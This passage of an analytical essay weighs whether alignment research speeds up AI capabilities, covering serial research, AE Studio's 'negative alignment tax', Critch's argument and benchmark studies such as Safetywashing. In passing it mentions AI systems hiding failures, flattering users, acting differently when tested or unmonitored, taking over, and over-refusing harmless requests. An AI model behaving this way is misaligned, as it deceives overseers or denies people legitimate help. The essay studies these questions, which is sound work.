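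This also affects which dual-purpose work he accepts. He is more favourable to abstract theory about minds and optimisation because its benefits for alignment are mostly serial, even though it might also help capability research. But he warns that an unusual idea could shorten the time to human-level AI by much more than a mainstream one is likely to, since nobody else may be close to finding it. He wants both kinds of researcher to be careful about publishing, which fits the earlier calculation of how much time secrecy gains. He isn't asking people to stop doing alignment research, which he considers humanity's biggest hope.

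Others who favor restraint propose different limits. Under a mild limit, safety researchers would stop advancing capabilities on purpose but could still do alignment work, which will sometimes advance them as a side effect. Under a strict one, they would share new ideas about AI only with trusted alignment researchers, because far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to align it.

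The best reply to Soares is that AI agents may shorten serial work. If agents could think through a theory ten times as fast as a person during the last three years before human-level AI, they could do 30 years of serial research in that time. Losing two years before the agents arrive might then do little harm, but losing two of the last three would lose 20 years of that research. Soares could answer that agents capable of this would already be close to dangerous, and that people might not be able to check their theories. The agents in Anthropic's August experiment did parallel work, producing about 150 methods per fault, and didn't develop a new theory of alignment.

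Judgments about these projects are also prone to bias. Most of a project's possible benefits to alignment lie in the future, so its author can argue for almost any conclusion and will probably decide that the project is worthwhile. Someone who dislikes the project can just as easily imagine harms.

### Speeding up the skills that alignment research needs

Some safety researchers want to advance certain capabilities deliberately. Ryan Greenblatt and a colleague, Stastny, would like AI systems to be able to automate safety research before they reach more dangerous milestones, because they think it is safer to hand research over to less capable models. This would mean improving skills such as reasoning about messy conceptual questions, while speeding up AI in general as little as possible. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, suggests improving strategic judgement, so that an AI might recognise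 that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He warns that a misaligned AI could use the same judgement to take over.

One critic objects that the skills AI models lack for automating alignment research are also the ones they lack for automating capability research. Both kinds of research require reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check, which current models do poorly. A method for improving this reasoning may also spread further than its inventors expect. The instruction "let's think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped inspire the training of reasoning models.

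Faster progress also hurts plans that need time. People campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method or developing ways to verify how companies use their chips would have less time. Better AI wouldn't necessarily make up for this. If models became good at lobbying, for example, the AI companies would have the best ones and the most compute, and would probably not use them to lobby for a pause.

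Finally, the critic argues that working directly on trustworthiness would help people hand research over to AI at least as much as improving its research skills would, and would speed up AI progress less. An AI needs both skill and trustworthiness before the handover. Companies will probably improve the skills anyway, but they still can't reliably stop models from flattering users. The critic suggests studying why models behave differently when they recognise a test.

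This objection doesn't prove that the other approach does harm, and the critic doesn't claim otherwise. A skill such as philosophical reasoning might be separable from the skills that capability research needs. The critic would take the objection less seriously if someone improved a narrow skill in a language model by a method that didn't work for other skills.

Alignment research may also become easier to automate without special effort. A comment on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI* argues that much of it would still work if agents could handle only tasks that take minutes or hours, whereas capability research will come to depend on tasks that take months. If so, agents could become useful for alignment first. Research on rare failures that appear only in long runs would be an exception.

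### Alignment that pays for itself

If an alignment method makes a company's product worse, the company may lose customers to competitors that don't use it. The software company AE Studio therefore recommends looking for methods that improve the product. Its September 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a "trillion dollar attractor state" pulling companies towards ever more capable AI. If nobody can remove that pull, a method that makes models both safer and more capable is better than one that only makes them safer, because even companies that don't care about safety will use it. The ideal method would eliminate the risk of human extinction and improve capability so much that nobody could compete without it.

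AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which all the leading companies adopted, although people still dispute how much it sped up AI. The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that alignment training improved large models but cost models with fewer than about ten billion parameters some capability. Another example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did about four times as well on a hard test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules.

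Many alignment researchers seem open to dual-purpose work. AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. Respondents had overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capability work. The survey measured what these researchers consider acceptable, not whether the work reduces risk.

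*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls an investment in alignment a tax if the company expects to lose money on it over the next three to 12 months, and calls an alignment method that makes money a windfall. Companies can choose only among the taxes and windfalls they know about, so a researcher who finds a new windfall can change what companies build without persuading them to care more about safety.

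*Anti-Slop Interventions?* considers it plausible that the greatest danger is "slop", convincing but poor work by AI systems. If so, the interests of alignment and capability researchers would also converge, because an AI that produces flawed safety plans is dangerous, and companies wouldn't want one that produces flawed business plans.

Commenters on AE Studio's essay question what "negative tax" means. One imagines an agent that thinks through the consequences of each action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable, but also checking whether it is ethical takes slightly longer. The technique therefore improves both capability and alignment, while its alignment part still imposes a small tax. The commenter also suspects that RLHF would make a model more capable if the people judging its answers ignored harmlessness.

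Another commenter points out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while safe AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI. For example, every alignment method so far might improve products by 5%, but the first safe human-level AI might still take two years longer to build than the first dangerous one, a delay that matters to a company in a race.

A third objection is that a company might improve its model more by spending the money on something else. If $10 million spent on an alignment method raises a model's test score by two points, and the same amount spent on ordinary training raises it by five, choosing the alignment method leaves the score three points lower than it could have been. AE Studio answers that alignment methods may be the cheapest way to improve some capabilities. That is possible, but each method would need its own comparison with the alternatives.

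The recent paper *Alignment Pretraining* found a small positive alignment tax. Synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the training text for its 6.9-billion-parameter models. Before any post-training, this addition reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on one set of test questions, and from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching synthetic text. Average performance on seven capability tests dropped by up to four percentage points. Researchers who pursued only alignment methods that don't reduce capabilities would miss this one, unless somebody found a way to prevent the drop.

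#### How much one safety group matters

People who want to go ahead also argue that a small group can hardly speed up companies that spend billions on capability research. An example with invented numbers shows why this is persuasive. Suppose that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 500 on alignment, and that a group of 20 produces results that count fully towards both. The group adds 0.2% to capability research and 4% to alignment research. Over three years, it brings capability progress forward by about two days and adds about 44 days' worth of alignment work.

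However, all the other groups can make the same argument. If all 500 alignment researchers work on dual-purpose projects, they add 5% to capability research and bring it forward by about 52 days over the three years. Research results are also very unequal, which the averages don't show, since most papers have no effect and a few change the whole field.

The critic of accelerating useful skills also sees a contradiction in what some researchers say about conceptual reasoning. They say it is easy to improve because companies have neglected it, but also that they won't speed up the companies because all the easy improvements are gone. These claims can't both be true if the skill matters for both alignment and capability research.

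### Critch's objection to dividing research into safety and capability

Critch argues that "AI safety and alignment advances almost always shorten AI timelines." Once a company can get a model to do what people want, it can release products sooner, and its developers get better tools. An obedient assistant can help write the code for an unsafe AI, and a truthful one can answer questions about how to build it. Interpretability tools help developers understand their models and so work faster.

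He doesn't conclude that alignment research is bad. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because the public could see what was coming. He thinks faster development can make people safer, for example by preventing a build-up of unused computing power that a later AI could suddenly exploit. A researcher who wants to do good therefore has to predict who will receive an idea and what they will do with it.

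Suppose a university group invents a probe that detects when a coding agent is hiding a failure. One company's safety team, which can delay a release, uses the probe to decide whether a model is ready. At another company, the product team uses it to fix the problems behind complaints that had been holding up a launch, and the model comes out two months earlier. The probe may have made both models more honest.

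This mechanism doesn't depend on a negative alignment tax. A method might lower a model's mathematics score by four points and still bring its release forward, if it reduces bad behaviour that had led the company to hold the model back. The company then uses the added safety to move faster, much as developers do in the race models with risk compensation.

"Almost always" is still a strong claim, and Critch supports it with examples rather than measurements. A method may also shorten the time to human-level AI by too little to matter. The greater difficulty is practical, since researchers can't choose who reads their published papers, and most know little about how AI companies make decisions. Critch admits that he has no simple way to tell which areas are safer to advance. His argument is more useful to people who control access to the work, such as a funder that can attach conditions to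 a grant or a safety institute that can share a finding with selected groups.

### The Safetywashing study

If safety and capability were completely inseparable, scores on every safety test would rise and fall with capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether they do. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

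cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ Bᵢⱼ.

Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j, and wⱼ is the weight of that test. The resulting single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. It ranged from 4.85 for a large Mixtral model to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

Ren and colleagues then compared the capability scores with safety scores, using Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, it is

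ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

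| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −0.31 |
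| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text games that reward ruthlessness | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first four safety tests looked much like additional capability tests, as did about half of all the safety tests. On others, more capable models did worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason this can happen. People may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful weapon designs and GPT-2 can't.

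The result can depend on how researchers score the same property. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so in its simplest form it gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. Across language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

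Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve anyway. They also dismiss much research on supervising highly capable AI as repackaged capability work, because results on its usual test questions closely track capability. This goes too far, because weak-to-strong experiments compare a student model with the same model trained on correct answers, so a more capable student doesn't automatically get a better result. Ren and colleagues reply that such controls tend to disappear once a test becomes popular. In image recognition research, for example, early measures of robustness controlled for general ability, but later work drifted away from them.

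### Follow-up studies in 2026

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. After removing eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or too little variation, they found that safety tests with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Tests labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, though the correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

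One widely reported bias test, BBQ, includes questions such as who is strong when the text says only that Maria and John go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In tests of refusal, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a company can't get top scores for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones just by training a more cautious model.

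Desai and colleagues also found that, among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, those scored by an AI judge resembled one another more than tests of the same concept did. A correlation between a safety test and a capability test may therefore partly reflect a shared scoring method.

Small samples are another problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four tests of agent safety. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. On one of the tests, a program that labelled everything unsafe would have beaten five models.

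### What correlations can show about diversion

If safety scores correlate strongly with model capability, a company might raise its safety score just by training a more capable model. That is a good reason to doubt an announcement that presents the higher score as progress on alignment.

A high correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't show that alignment work made models more capable. The companies with the largest training runs may also spend the most on safety training, in which case both scores would rise together even if neither kind of work affected the other. A low correlation doesn't rule out the diversion of alignment tools to capability work. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't rise with capability, but a company could still reassign the agents that improve this resistance to capability work. Correlations across models also can't show when a company adopted a method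 or how soon it would have found another.

To measure a method's effect, researchers have to train the same model with and without it, as in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment. Training a third version with the same effort put into ordinary capability training would show what the developer gave up by using the method. Comparing the three still wouldn't show whether the developer released its product sooner, which is the effect Critch describes.

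### Evidence that could change people's minds

Soares's case depends on how much alignment research is serial and whether AI can shorten the serial part. If AI agents produced a new theory within months that human experts could check and use, he would have less reason to protect every year of research time. If agents kept fixing measurable faults for several years without making progress on the conceptual problems, those who rely on automated research should move towards his view.

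The claim that small groups don't matter depends on how soon companies would have made the same gains anyway. Companies' training records could show which outside methods they adopted and how much each one helped. If companies without a method usually caught up within weeks, holding it back would achieve little. But a short average delay would not be reassuring if, in even a few cases, a safety group's idea had saved a leading company a year.

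AE Studio needs evidence that profitable alignment methods also prevent failures that customers don't notice. Researchers could check whether methods that companies adopted to improve their products also reduce hidden sabotage or bad behaviour in situations that appear unmonitored. If the methods reduced only visible faults, companies would have better products but the more dangerous problems would remain.

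The most useful evidence for assessing Critch's argument would be records of why companies delayed their models and what allowed them to go ahead. If better alignment methods regularly ended those delays, they sped up releases even where they reduced capability somewhat. If safety teams used the same methods to find new problems and delay models for longer, Critch's "almost always" would be wrong, at least at companies where those teams have the power to block a release.
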